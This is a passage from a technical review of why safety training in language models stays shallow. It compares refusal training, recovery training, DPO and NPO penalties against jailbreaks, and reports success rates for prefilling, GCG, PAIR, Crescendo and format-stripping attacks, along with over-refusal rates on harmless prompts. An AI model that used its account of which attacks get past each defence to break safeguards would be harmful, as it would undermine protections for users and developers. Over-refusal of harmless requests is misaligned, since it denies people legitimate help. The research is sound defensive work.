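The exact theorem needs a strong premise. The harm horizon lies at the fifth token only if every possible continuation of the first five tokens gets the same score. Those continuations include an immediate refusal, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives a token a probability of zero. Under this premise, a model that backed out after five harmful tokens would score as badly as one that carried on. There would then be no reason to want deeper alignment, whereas prefilling is a problem because later tokens still affect how harmful the output is.

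Real responses support this. *Kelp* (2025), which presents a monitor that checks text as a model writes it, used another language model to find the first harmful word in each response. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples. Qi and colleagues found that many of Llama-2-Chat's responses were still judged harmless after forty harmful tokens had been prefilled.

The softer version is still consistent with this evidence, because harm can be predictable long before any harmful word appears. An opening such as "Sure, here is" contains nothing harmful, yet it can raise expected harm from 5% to 90%. Information about harm depends on how the model usually continues, so it can be concentrated in the opening even when the dangerous content comes two hundred words later.

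In reasoning models, the outcome may be predictable even earlier. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier predicted well whether the final response would refuse or comply, and much better than classifiers given only text. The test used one response per prompt, so it mainly shows that some prompts lead to refusals and others to compliance. If the prompt determines the outcome, expected harm starts near 0 or 1 and hardly changes during the response. Harm information is then low at every position, so reinforcement learning gets little training signal.

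Young also concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective. This holds under a strict early horizon, but not in the two-step example. With the starting model as the reference and harm weighted by $\lambda = 5$, the optimal solution multiplies the probability of the fully harmful response by $e^{-5}$ and rescales the rest. The resulting model is deeply aligned, since the harmful opening has a probability of about 8% and the harmful continuation after it falls from 95% to 11%. At the continuation, the harm term and the KL penalty are both weighted by $p$, so $p$ cancels out of the solution, but it still sets how fast training reaches that solution.

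In this example, the objective rewards deep alignment, but gradient descent approaches it very slowly. Young's calculation of the ideal solution can hide this because it averages each position's KL divergence over the model's own responses. A large change after an opening that the model writes once in a thousand times adds almost nothing to that average. In practice, slow training has much the same result as an objective that doesn't reward deep alignment, since developers stop training long before such a weak signal has had its effect. But because this objective does reward it, a developer could get deeper alignment from the same harm score by changing which partial responses come up in training.

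Young points out that a real reward model used to score harm may also have a horizon of its own, as an accident of its training. An extreme case would be a judge that looks only for phrases such as "I cannot" in the first sentence. The exact theorem would then apply, and training would not directly change anything after that sentence.

### Some change reaches later tokens anyway

A model's predictions at later positions can change even when those positions contribute no gradient, because an update that makes refusals more likely at the start also changes parameters that all positions share. Young acknowledges this in an appendix, calls such changes incidental, and proves that beyond the harm horizon they are uncorrelated with harm. Young also predicts there that, late in a response, an aligned model should differ from its base model but be no more likely than the base model to return to a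 refusal after a harmful prefix.

Measurements by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* fit the first half of the prediction. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at late ones. So safety training had changed late predictions, though much less than early ones. Many of the tokens that the base model still favoured more than the aligned one did were punctuation and formatting, which have little to do with safety.

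They attribute the decline to gradients that weaken with position, partly because early tokens influence every later prediction while late tokens influence few. This explanation is incomplete. The training loss weights each token's log-probability equally, and if position alone caused the decline, it would also be hard to teach a model to end a poem or a program differently. Position alone also doesn't explain the high late-token divergence in *SAVeR$^2$*.

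Another experiment by Bach and colleagues casts some doubt on the second half of Young's prediction. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, they lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerates any changes safety training had made. The success rate of an attack that prefilled four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating those changes would not have helped unless they already favoured safety just after a harmful opening. Four tokens is a short prefix, though, and the result might not hold after a hundred.

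Ma and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because one of their rewards has a horizon by design. The model writes its decision to comply or refuse before its reply, and this reward depends only on whether that decision is right for the conversation and whether any reply follows. After the decision, hardly anything the model writes can change the score, so Young's theorem implies almost no gradient on the reply's tokens.

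Some of their results fit the theorem. The divergence between the trained and untrained models peaked near the position where the decision usually falls, then faded. This is a rough check, because the researchers measured the divergence along replies by the original model, which contain no decision. When they blocked the gradient from every token of the reply, the model stayed at least as safe, although it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Most of the safety evidently came from training the tokens up to the decision.

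But the replies had changed too. On 104 attack conversations kept out of training, the researchers replaced the model's deliberation with one that ended in a decision to comply, then let the model write the reply. The untrained models mostly produced harmful replies. The trained models were far safer, and the Llama model trained with this reward was about as safe as when it made its own decision. The training had never scored the content of a reply, so it presumably made the replies safer through shared parameters.

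This does not contradict Young's proof, which concerns the score used in training. Once that score is settled, no later change can correlate with it. An "incidental" change can still make a large difference to whether the text is actually harmful, which is what an attacker cares about. Such changes can't be relied on, however. Ma and colleagues left a decision to refuse in place and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. The trained Llama model lost its safety only gradually as the prefix grew, but the trained Qwen3-8B did little better than its untrained version once the prefix was long.

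### Confident continuation

DPO trains on fixed harmful answers, which removes the problem of rare openings. Young counts DPO among the methods the theory covers because it too compares whole responses and keeps the model close to a reference. But the theorem concerns an average over the model's own responses, while DPO's gradient comes from stored ones, so why DPO leaves late tokens unchanged would need another explanation.

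Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation for both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. A base model tends to continue what a text has started doing, whether that is refusing or giving instructions. They call this autoregressive consistency, and define it to mean that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$.

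Their proof begins with how sensitive the probabilities are to the logits. Let $A$ be the table of derivatives of every token's probability with respect to every logit, and measure its size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the next token has probability $P$, then

$$\|A\|^2 \le 1 - P^2 < 2\epsilon$$

When the model is nearly certain, the probabilities barely respond to a change in the logits. If the logits themselves respond to the parameters by at most a constant $C$, then each late token contributes at most

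$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

to the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. DPO's gradient is a weighted difference between the same kind of terms for the refusal and for the harmful answer, so a similar limit applies. One small update leaves late predictions nearly as confident as before, which keeps the next update small as well, and the full theorem repeats this argument over many steps. The result is that late predictions stay close to the base model's.

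Lyu and colleagues also tested the premise using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions, as they expected, but levelled off around 0.5, well below 1.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit of $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ on the size of $A$ is 1, which excludes nothing because the size of $A$ can never exceed 0.5 for any set of probabilities. The limit excludes some values only when the next token's probability is above 87.5%. Supervised fine-tuning still pushes the logit of a token at 50% probability by 0.5, compared with 0.9 for a token at 10%, and a typical response has far more late tokens than early ones. On these numbers, the gradient need not be concentrated at the start.

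The authors reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because many wordings can express the same continuation. This supports their conclusion more than their proof, because the gradient on a token with 50% probability may mostly teach the model to prefer one wording over another. The model could therefore receive plenty of gradient from late tokens without learning anything about safety. An average of 0.5 can also come from a mixture of near-certain tokens and tokens the model considered very unlikely, in which case the proof would apply only to the near-certain ones.

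The theorem also applies only while the total movement of the parameters stays within a limit that depends on the model's confidence. If late probabilities may change by at most 0.01, the parameters can move about six times as far in a model that is 99% sure of each late token as in one that is 50% sure. Longer training can exceed the limit, and the theorem then no longer applies. The theorem explains why late predictions might change little, but it assumes that the model learns the early tokens.

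Longer training matters most for the part of DPO that pushes harmful answers down. Gradient ascent pushes a token down harder as it becomes less likely. With steps of size 1 that adjust only the token's logit, a harmful token takes about 100 steps to fall from 99% probability to 50%, then only six more to fall below 1%. High initial confidence therefore delays the change without preventing it, but DPO's weight can fade before the delay is over.

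For supervised fine-tuning on refusals, the explanation is simpler and needs no theorem about gradients. The training examples contain no harmful response prefixes, so even a large gradient at late tokens would directly teach the model only how to finish a refusal.

### Which penalties get past both problems?

We can compare the methods directly on the two-step example. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the harmful opening from $p = 0.6$ to $p = 0.001$, while the harmful continuation still has probability $q = 0.95$. The table gives each method's push on the continuation's logit. DPO and NPO use $\beta = 0.5$, with the starting model as their reference.

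| Training | Push on the harmful continuation | Depends on the model writing the opening | Weak when the model is sure how to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on refusals | 0 | never visits the continuation | does not apply |
| Expected harm, on the model's own responses | 0.00005 | yes | yes |
| DPO on a refusal and a harmful answer | 0.0006 | no | yes |
| NPO on a harmful answer | 0.004 | no | yes |
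| Expected harm, on responses that start from the harmful opening | 0.05 | no | yes |
| Gradient ascent on a harmful answer | 0.05 | no | yes |
| Unlikelihood on the continuation | 0.95 | no | no |
| SFT on backing out after the opening | 0.95 | no | no |

Young's argument does not apply to penalties on fixed harmful answers, because the model did not generate the opening. DPO and NPO still lose most of their effect, because a drop in the opening's probability is enough to shrink the weight they give the whole answer. Gradient ascent has no such weight, so it keeps lowering the answer's probability.

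Unlikelihood training escapes both arguments, provided that the developer can choose which tokens in the harmful continuation to penalise.

The last row is recovery training. Young proposes a penalty of this kind for failing to back out at any position in a harmful prefix. In the example, it has exactly the same effect as unlikelihood, because backing out is the only alternative to continuing. With a real vocabulary the two differ, because only recovery training specifies what should replace the harmful continuation.

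The table lists expected harm twice, with the same judge and the same score. The push on the continuation is 1,000 times larger when training starts each response from the harmful opening than when the model has to write the opening itself. Even when training supplies the opening, the model's confidence can weaken the push, which would be only 0.001 at $q = 0.999$.

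## Which does better when both are tried on the same model?

Refusal training did better than penalising harmful answers in one of the two most direct comparisons, but a penalty did much better in the other. Much of the difference comes from the refusal training, which started from harmful prefixes in the first study and from the prompt alone in the second. The studies also used different attacks and judges, and suppressed harmful answers to different degrees.

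### Refusals that start from a harmful prefix

Zhao and colleagues ran the first comparison on two small open models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They took 220 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI and 180 from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests in 45 categories. For each instruction, the original model wrote a refusal, and a copy they had fine-tuned to comply wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked the pairs by hand. With each method, they trained the model for ten passes through this data, mixed with 400 ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities.

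DOOR combined refusal training that starts from a harmful prefix, known as recovery training, with NPO on the harmful answer. W-DOOR also weighted each refusal token by the fifth root of the ratio between its probability under a DPO-trained model and its probability under the reference model. A token that DPO had made 32 times as likely therefore counted double. The weighting was meant to emphasise words such as "cannot", on which a return to safety depends.

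For the prefilling test, the researchers used SORRY-Bench requests that they had kept out of training, and began each response with 3 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. GPT-4o mini judged whether the response broke a policy against dangerous, hateful, sexual or harassing content. The researchers also tried two automated attacks that change the prompt, GCG and AutoDAN, on requests from HarmBench, another standard set. GCG adds a string of characters that often looks like nonsense, while AutoDAN writes readable text. The table gives attack success rates.

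| Training | Llama: prefilling | Llama: GCG | Llama: AutoDAN | Gemma: prefilling | Gemma: GCG | Gemma: AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Refusals from harmful prefixes | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

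Refusal training accounted for most of the reduction in successful prefilling attacks, and adding NPO lowered the success rate on Llama by only another 1.6 points. NPO helped more against GCG, where it cut the remaining successes by about a third on both models. DPO did much worse than refusal training against prefilling but about as well against GCG. Its disadvantage was therefore mostly in how the model continued from a harmful prefix, which is what the refusal training covered.

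The GCG and AutoDAN results probably overstate how robust all the methods are. The researchers optimised those attacks against the original model and reused them on the trained ones, whereas a real attacker could optimise against the trained model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions without harmful prefixes. Every method did worse without them, and the models became more vulnerable as the test prefix grew longer. DPO gained less from the prefixes than refusal training did. Prefilling attacks succeeded about as often against NPO alone, which doesn't train refusals, as against DPO. Plain gradient ascent seriously damaged general ability, as it had in the unlearning experiments.

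Measurements of the model's predictions at different points in the response help explain this. Refusal training from harmful prefixes changed these predictions fairly evenly along the response, while DPO and NPO mainly changed those for the first few tokens. After a harmful prefix, the DPO model gave the refusal's tokens an even lower probability than the original model did. The DPO and NPO results roughly match the prediction from the two-step example.

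W-DOOR lowered the probability of harmful tokens late in the response much more than the other methods did. The researchers attribute this to its weighting of refusal tokens, which gives less weight to words that refusals and harmful answers share. But their formula for W-DOOR also applies NPO to each harmful token separately, whereas DOOR applies it to the whole answer. With separate terms, a drop in the first token's probability no longer weakens the penalty on later tokens, so this change alone could explain the result.

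### Longer conversations and harmless requests

The gains nearly disappeared in longer conversations. The researchers used Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful one over up to ten turns. On Llama, the attack succeeded in 52.1% of conversations with the original model, 52.1% with DPO, 51.1% with refusal training, 48.9% with DOOR and 44.7% with W-DOOR. There were only 94 conversations, so W-DOOR prevented just seven successful attacks. A method that acts on the model's internal states had a much lower attack success rate, 21.3%.

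Zhao and colleagues report that the methods rank consistently across attacks, but the order changed on Gemma. W-DOOR reduced the success rate from 55.4% to 34.7%, followed by DPO (44.6%), refusal training (50.5%) and DOOR (52.5%). Good results against prefilling therefore don't reliably predict results against this multi-turn attack, probably because the training data contained no long conversations. The test was also artificial, because the original model had written every reply except the last. A trained model might have refused several turns earlier, or an attacker might have adapted to it.

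HellaSwag is a common-sense test in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short passage. Llama's score fell only slightly under each of these methods, from 57.7% to 56.4% after either DPO or refusal training, and to 57.3% after W-DOOR. Gemma's score fell from 53.6% to 47.8% after DPO, but only to 51.3% after refusal training and 50.7% after W-DOOR.

The researchers measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer program. Llama's refusal rate was 40.9% originally, 45.6% after DPO, 39.6% after refusal training and 44.0% after W-DOOR. These figures look unreliable. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, but the researchers report using 350, so some may have been prompts that a model should refuse. DOOR and W-DOOR also have rates that are identical to three decimal places on both Llama and Gemma.

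Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. They found that the original model refused 2% of 100 safe XSTest prompts and the W-DOOR model refused 9%. They also tried ten ways of rewording SORRY-Bench requests, such as adding a role-play or a claim of expert approval. W-DOOR reduced the average success rate of these rewordings only from 41.6% to 35.4%, even though its training had probably included some of the same requests in their original wording.

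Their own method, which uses ordinary DPO while gradually switching off the neurons that matter most to the model's existing safety, reached 13.2%. They have an interest in the rival method doing badly, but they used its published settings. Their result suggests that a model that strongly resists prefilling attacks can still be easy to break with persuasion.

### Refusals that start from the prompt

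The second comparison, *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, tests whether a model that unlearns some harmful answers also becomes less likely to give others. Zhang and colleagues split 200 harmful requests from HarmBench evenly between training and testing. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama-3-8B without safeguards wrote the harmful answers. Training also included 1,000 harmless conversations, but no jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training) and no refusals after harmful prefixes.

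They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in several ways. One used supervised fine-tuning on the refusals, and another, Safe Unlearning, added NPO on the harmful answers. They also ran DPO with a large and a small $\beta$; the small one suppresses harmful answers much further. The table gives Llama's results on the 100 unseen requests, except in the last column, which gives its refusal rate on 250 harmless XSTest prompts. "Written jailbreaks" are ten prompts that people wrote, and PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps revising the request.

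| Training | Plain request | Written jailbreaks | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity of harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations only | 25% | 67.8% | 80% | 87% | 1.71 | 4.0% |
| Refusals | 17% | 54.3% | 69% | 88% | 1.74 | 4.4% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 0% | 24.1% | 48% | 12% | 2.2 | 8.8% |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 0% | 855,000 | 35.6% |
| Refusals and NPO | 0% | 0.8% | 15% | 0% | 589,000 | 29.6% |

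Adding the penalty to refusal training cut the success rate of prefilling from 88% to zero on requests that the model had not seen in training. On Mistral, the rate fell from 85% to zero. The researchers call this spread to unseen requests a ripple effect. They found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, where prefilling succeeded on 76% to 91% of requests after refusal training and on none after Safe Unlearning.

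Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives each token. Refusal training left this mean almost unchanged, at about 57%, while the penalty reduced it to less than two in a million.

The refusal baseline was weak, however. After four passes through the data, Llama still gave harmful responses to 16 of the 100 plain requests it had been trained to refuse, and Mistral to 25. DPO and Safe Unlearning brought both counts down to zero with the same number of passes. Zhao and colleagues trained for ten passes at a higher learning rate, so part of the gap in the second study may come from too little refusal training, although more passes would not have added harmful prefixes to the data.

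The penalty also led the models to refuse more harmless prompts than refusal training did. Llama refused 4.4% of harmless XSTest prompts after refusal training but 29.6% after Safe Unlearning. On Mistral the increase was small, from 5.6% to 7.2%. General knowledge scores barely changed on either model. The two models also still gave useful answers to 97% and 99% of 100 separate harmless questions on subjects close to the harmful ones, such as the legal uses of a tool that criminals also use. The extra refusals therefore seem to result more from prompts sounding dangerous than from lost knowledge.

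Safe Unlearning promotes refusals as well as penalising harmful outputs, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. When the researchers removed the refusal term, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition.

### What spreads to unseen requests?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to jailbreaks changing the request much more than the answer. In a two-dimensional projection of the model's internal states, plain harmful requests formed one cluster and jailbreak versions formed others. Harmful responses to quite different requests lay close together and apart from harmless responses. A refusal learned for the first cluster of requests might therefore not carry over to the others, while a penalty on some harmful responses could also affect similar ones.

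This is plausible, but the projection shows only that the states lie near each other. The prompt still mattered after unlearning. In one harmful answer, the probability of an ordinary opening word, "Here", fell from 35% to about two in a hundred billion. In an answer about business etiquette, it fell only from 93.4% to 92.8%. The model had evidently learned from the penalty to treat the same word differently depending on the request. So a model trained with a penalty on outputs still has to recognise a harmful prompt.

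The researchers also conclude that thorough suppression is essential, since the methods with the highest perplexity usually had the lowest attack success. But DPO with a large $\beta$ reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama from 87% to 12% while perplexity rose only from 1.71 to 2.2. In a 100-token answer, making five tokens about 150 times less likely would produce that rise. If those five tokens come at points where the model could switch to refusing, they may matter more for safety than the other 95.

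PAIR still succeeded on 15% of the unseen requests against Llama and 26% against Mistral. Many of the successful attacks involved open-ended requests, such as persuasive articles for a false or hateful claim. Penalising one harmful article does little to prevent another because the two can share hardly any content, whereas sets of instructions for the same crime usually overlap.

### Later comparisons

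Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, started from four base models and trained them on 4,000 safety examples mixed with 16,000 general ones. They then applied DPO to the result and tested it on 20 rewordings of SORRY-Bench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate fell at every step:

| Base model | No training | Refusals | Refusals, then DPO | Refusals with reasons | Alignment-Weighted DPO |
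|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% | 26.0% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% | 11.3% | 1.0% | 7.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.4% | 30.2% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 0.9% |

In the fourth column, the model learned to explain why a request was harmful before refusing it. On Llama-2, this worked better than training on plain refusals and then applying DPO, so the quality of the refusals can matter as much as having a penalty. For the last column, the model trained to give reasons wrote several responses to jailbreak prompts, and a judge scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. The model was then trained with DPO, with more weight on whichever part differed more in harmfulness between the two responses in a pair.

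That weighting alone made only a modest difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary DPO on the same data scored 1.8%, compared with 0.8% with the weights, and most of the gap came from requests written in code or cipher. Mistral's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, apparently dropped from 48.3% to 41.5% after ordinary DPO. But the paper reports an identical accuracy and spread for DPO on Llama-2, so at least one of these results may be a copying error.

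Hu and colleagues trained their DPO models for an extra stage on extra data, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from suppressing harmful answers. Their "prefix attack" makes the model skip its reasoning but leaves it free to open its answer with a refusal, so it does not test shallow alignment.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, suppress harmful outputs in a more targeted way. They find the token that contributes most to a harmful response, trace it to particular layers and edit the weights there, while limiting the effect on harmless text. On jailbreak versions of one set of questions, attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 71.5% of the time after refusal training, 24.5% after DPO and 7.9% after their edits. When they tested Safe Unlearning, the rate was 6.9%, which gives that method some independent support but contradicts their statement that SafeLLM always had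 the lowest rate.

 

These figures deserve limited weight, because GPT-J, an old base model with no chat training, scores far above Vicuna, a chat model, on a test of chat quality. The study also has no prefilling test. Its perplexities are still relevant to the ripple-effect study, because they show that heavier suppression on average does not guarantee fewer successful attacks. After DPO, Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers was 270 for one set of questions and 870,000 for another, yet jailbreaks succeeded less often on the first set (11.7%) than on the second (21.9%).

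### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent conflict goes away once we look at what changed between the two models in each comparison:

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: refusals from harmful prefixes, then DOOR | added NPO | prefilling on Llama-3-8B: 7.1% to 5.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues: DOOR, then W-DOOR | weighted the refusal tokens, and apparently applied NPO token by token | prefilling on Llama-3-8B: 5.5% to 3.4% |
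| Zhang and colleagues: refusals from the prompt, then Safe Unlearning | added NPO | prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B: 88% to 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: DPO with a large $\beta$, then a small one | suppressed harmful answers further | prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B: 12% to 0% |
| Hu and colleagues: refusals, then DPO | added a training stage, new data and a penalty | rewordings on Llama-3.1-8B: 9.2% to 1.0% |
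| Li and colleagues: refusals or SafeLLM | replaced the whole method | jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B-Chat: 71.5% or 7.9% |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) made a large difference when the training refusals came directly after the prompt, but only a small one when they came after harmful prefixes. The two remedies may overlap, since either can stop a model from continuing a short harmful prefix, which leaves little for the other to fix.

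On their own, DPO and NPO did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which used $\beta = 0.5$ throughout and gave the safety losses only a fifth of the total weight. In the ripple-effect study, a smaller $\beta$ was enough to take DPO from 12% to zero. Zhao and colleagues may therefore have tested penalties that stopped too early, though stronger ones would probably have caused more over-refusal.

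"Prefilling" also refers to different tests. Zhao and colleagues inserted up to 25 tokens of an actual harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues inserted a stock opening that promises to give the instructions, similar to the openings their penalty had already suppressed. A model could learn to stop after such an opening and still continue when started partway through the instructions.

The choice of judge can change the results even more than the choice of attack. Hu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench requests reworded with persuasion techniques, as did Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. With GPT-4o judging harmfulness, the average attack success rate was 7.9%. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, which decides whether the response fulfils the request, it was between 71% and 83% on the four techniques reported individually. Differences in how the researchers generated the responses may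 account for some of this gap, but a persuasive rewording can also draw an answer that fulfils the request without being very harmful.

Scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions and on the choice of judge. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased their judge's instructions, the new scores for whole responses correlated at only 0.67 with the old ones. In Zhao and colleagues' multi-turn test, Crescendo's own judge had counted every selected conversation as ending in harm, but GPT-4o mini counted only 52.1% of the original Llama's final replies as harmful. Success rates from different studies therefore can't be compared to find the best method, and even the result of a comparison within one study could change with a different judge.

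A fairer comparison would train one model to refuse after harmful prefixes and another with a strong penalty on harmful outputs, using the same requests and keeping their over-refusal rates similar. It would then test both on prefixes of many lengths, because length could change the outcome. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues prefilled up to 2,500 tokens, a hundred times the longest prefix in the DOOR experiments, and found that existing training defences weakened as the harmful text grew longer.

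## Does the model need practice at recovering from a harmful start?

Recovery training gives a model practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary refusal training does not. Qi and colleagues introduced it in the same paper where they diagnosed shallow alignment, and tried it on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

They put together 256 triplets, each with a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal straight after the prompt. The other half, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer came in between, with $k$ a random number from 1 to 100. The loss is

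$$L(\theta) = 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The first term covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to follow a harmful prefix with a refusal but doesn't learn to write the prefix. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction from the public Alpaca dataset, and $y'$ is the answer the model gave before this training. That term keeps the model useful by training it to reproduce its old answers to harmless requests.

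| Attack on HEx-PHI requests | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (altered prompts) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The last two rows show attacks that were not in the training examples. GCG's success rate fell by only about half, so practice at recovering helps less when the attack works through the prompt. After this training, the model's predictions late in a harmful answer also differed from the base model's much more than before.

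The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval doesn't test for over-refusal, but *Any-Depth Alignment* reports more of it in a recovery-trained Llama-2. A recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B, however, refused 12.8% of XSTest's prompts, slightly fewer than the original model's 14.0%.

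Lyu and colleagues tested whether any extra refusal training would have done as well, using the same 256 triplets and the same model. A 25-token harmful prefix still succeeded 75.3% of the time when the model was trained on refusals that came straight after the prompt, compared with 3.8% when it was trained on refusals that came after harmful prefixes. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, which is looser than a judgment of harm, but they used the same test for both versions. The difference must come almost entirely from where the refusals started.

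### Practice at every position

Each time a triplet comes up in this training, the model practises turning back at one position only. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, proposed Decoupled Refusal Training, which adds practice at all the others:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term is recovery training, with the harmful answer cut off at any point. The second term raises the probability of the word "sorry" at every position in that answer, so a 200-token answer gives the model 200 chances, instead of one, to learn to switch to a refusal.

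The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on 3,000 triplets and 60,000 ordinary examples. For comparison, they gave other copies standard refusal training with 6,000 safety examples. People judged the responses to six kinds of attack. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attacks succeeded on average 70.6% of the time after standard training and 8.8% after the new method. The model's average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness was 81.9 after standard training and 81.4 after the new method.

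The largest difference came from an attack that strips out the chat formatting, so that the model treats the request as text to complete. It succeeded 95% of the time after standard training and 4% after the new method. Attacks that disguise the request worked more often against the new method. Requests hidden in computer code succeeded 21.5% of the time, and PAIR 24%.

When the researchers applied the method to the version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained for chat and safety, the format-stripping attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5.5%. The AlpacaEval score fell from 97.8 to 94.3, a larger drop than on the model without that training.

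In a related method called backtracking, the model learns to produce a special token that means "discard what I have written and start again", and the software around it then deletes the harmful text. With recovery training, the harmful prefix stays in the output, followed by a refusal. Backtracking gives a cleaner result, but it depends on software that acts on the token, and if the answer is shown as the model writes it, a reader may see the harmful text before it is deleted. Someone who runs the model privately can also ignore the token.

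### How strong does the push have to be?

Young takes a theoretical approach to recovery. The proposal defines a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", that suggest a return to safety. At each position in a harmful prefix, training adds a penalty proportional to the probability that the next token is *not* a recovery token. A KL penalty still keeps the model close to the base model.

We can work out the ideal result at a single position. Let $p_0$ be the base model's total probability for recovery tokens, $q$ the trained model's, and $s$ the strength of the penalty. For any given $q$, the trained model stays closest to the base model if it scales all recovery tokens by one factor and all other tokens by another. The divergence is then

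$$D = q \log\frac{q}{p_0} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p_0}$$

and the quantity to minimise is $s(1-q) + D$. Setting its derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + s$$

The left side is the log-odds of recovery, so the penalty adds $s$ to the base model's log-odds. The table shows the effect of different penalty strengths and how much divergence each requires.

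| Base probability of recovery | Strength $s$ | Trained probability | Divergence at this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.90 | 5.9 |
| 0.000001 | 9.1 | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 0.90 | 12.1 |

Raising the probability of a refusing first word from 10% to 99% takes a divergence of about 2.2 from the base model. Recovering reliably from deep inside a harmful answer can take several times as much at a single position, because the base model is so unlikely to turn back there. Young therefore expects that a model that can recover at every depth has to move further from its base model and may lose some fluency or knowledge.

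I wouldn't read the last column as a direct measure of lost ability, though.

A developer wants the model to differ from its base model after a harmful prefix, and harmless conversations never contain one. But training this difference can still make harmless responses worse, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. Only an experiment can measure how much worse. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the model lost 2.3 points on AlpacaEval.

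The usual KL penalty also limits recovery less than the table suggests, because it averages over the model's own responses, which rarely contain a harmful prefix. Young notes in an appendix that if such a prefix is 100 times as common in the recovery examples as in those responses, the effective shift is $100s$.

Young also allows the penalty to weaken with depth, which limits the total divergence but makes the alignment shallow again. If the strength starts at 9.1 and shrinks by 5% per token, it is 0.74 at the fiftieth token, where it raises a base probability of 0.001 only to 0.002.

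This analysis describes where training would end up, but Young ran no experiments to test whether it gets there. The penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of recovery is $q(1-q)$, or about 0.001 when $q = 0.001$, so training would start very slowly. The losses of Qi and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead, which gives a gradient of magnitude 0.999 at the same point. A recovery token also doesn't guarantee a recovery, since one of Young's examples, "I", could begin either "I cannot help" or "I will explain".

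### Harmful tokens that stay near the top

In Young's solution, the probability of every token outside the recovery set shrinks by the same factor, so those tokens keep their order. Even if recovery tokens rise to 90% of the total probability, the harmful continuation that the base model rated most likely may still be the most likely token outside that set. Ordinary sampling would seldom pick it, but someone who runs the model can choose tokens by another rule.

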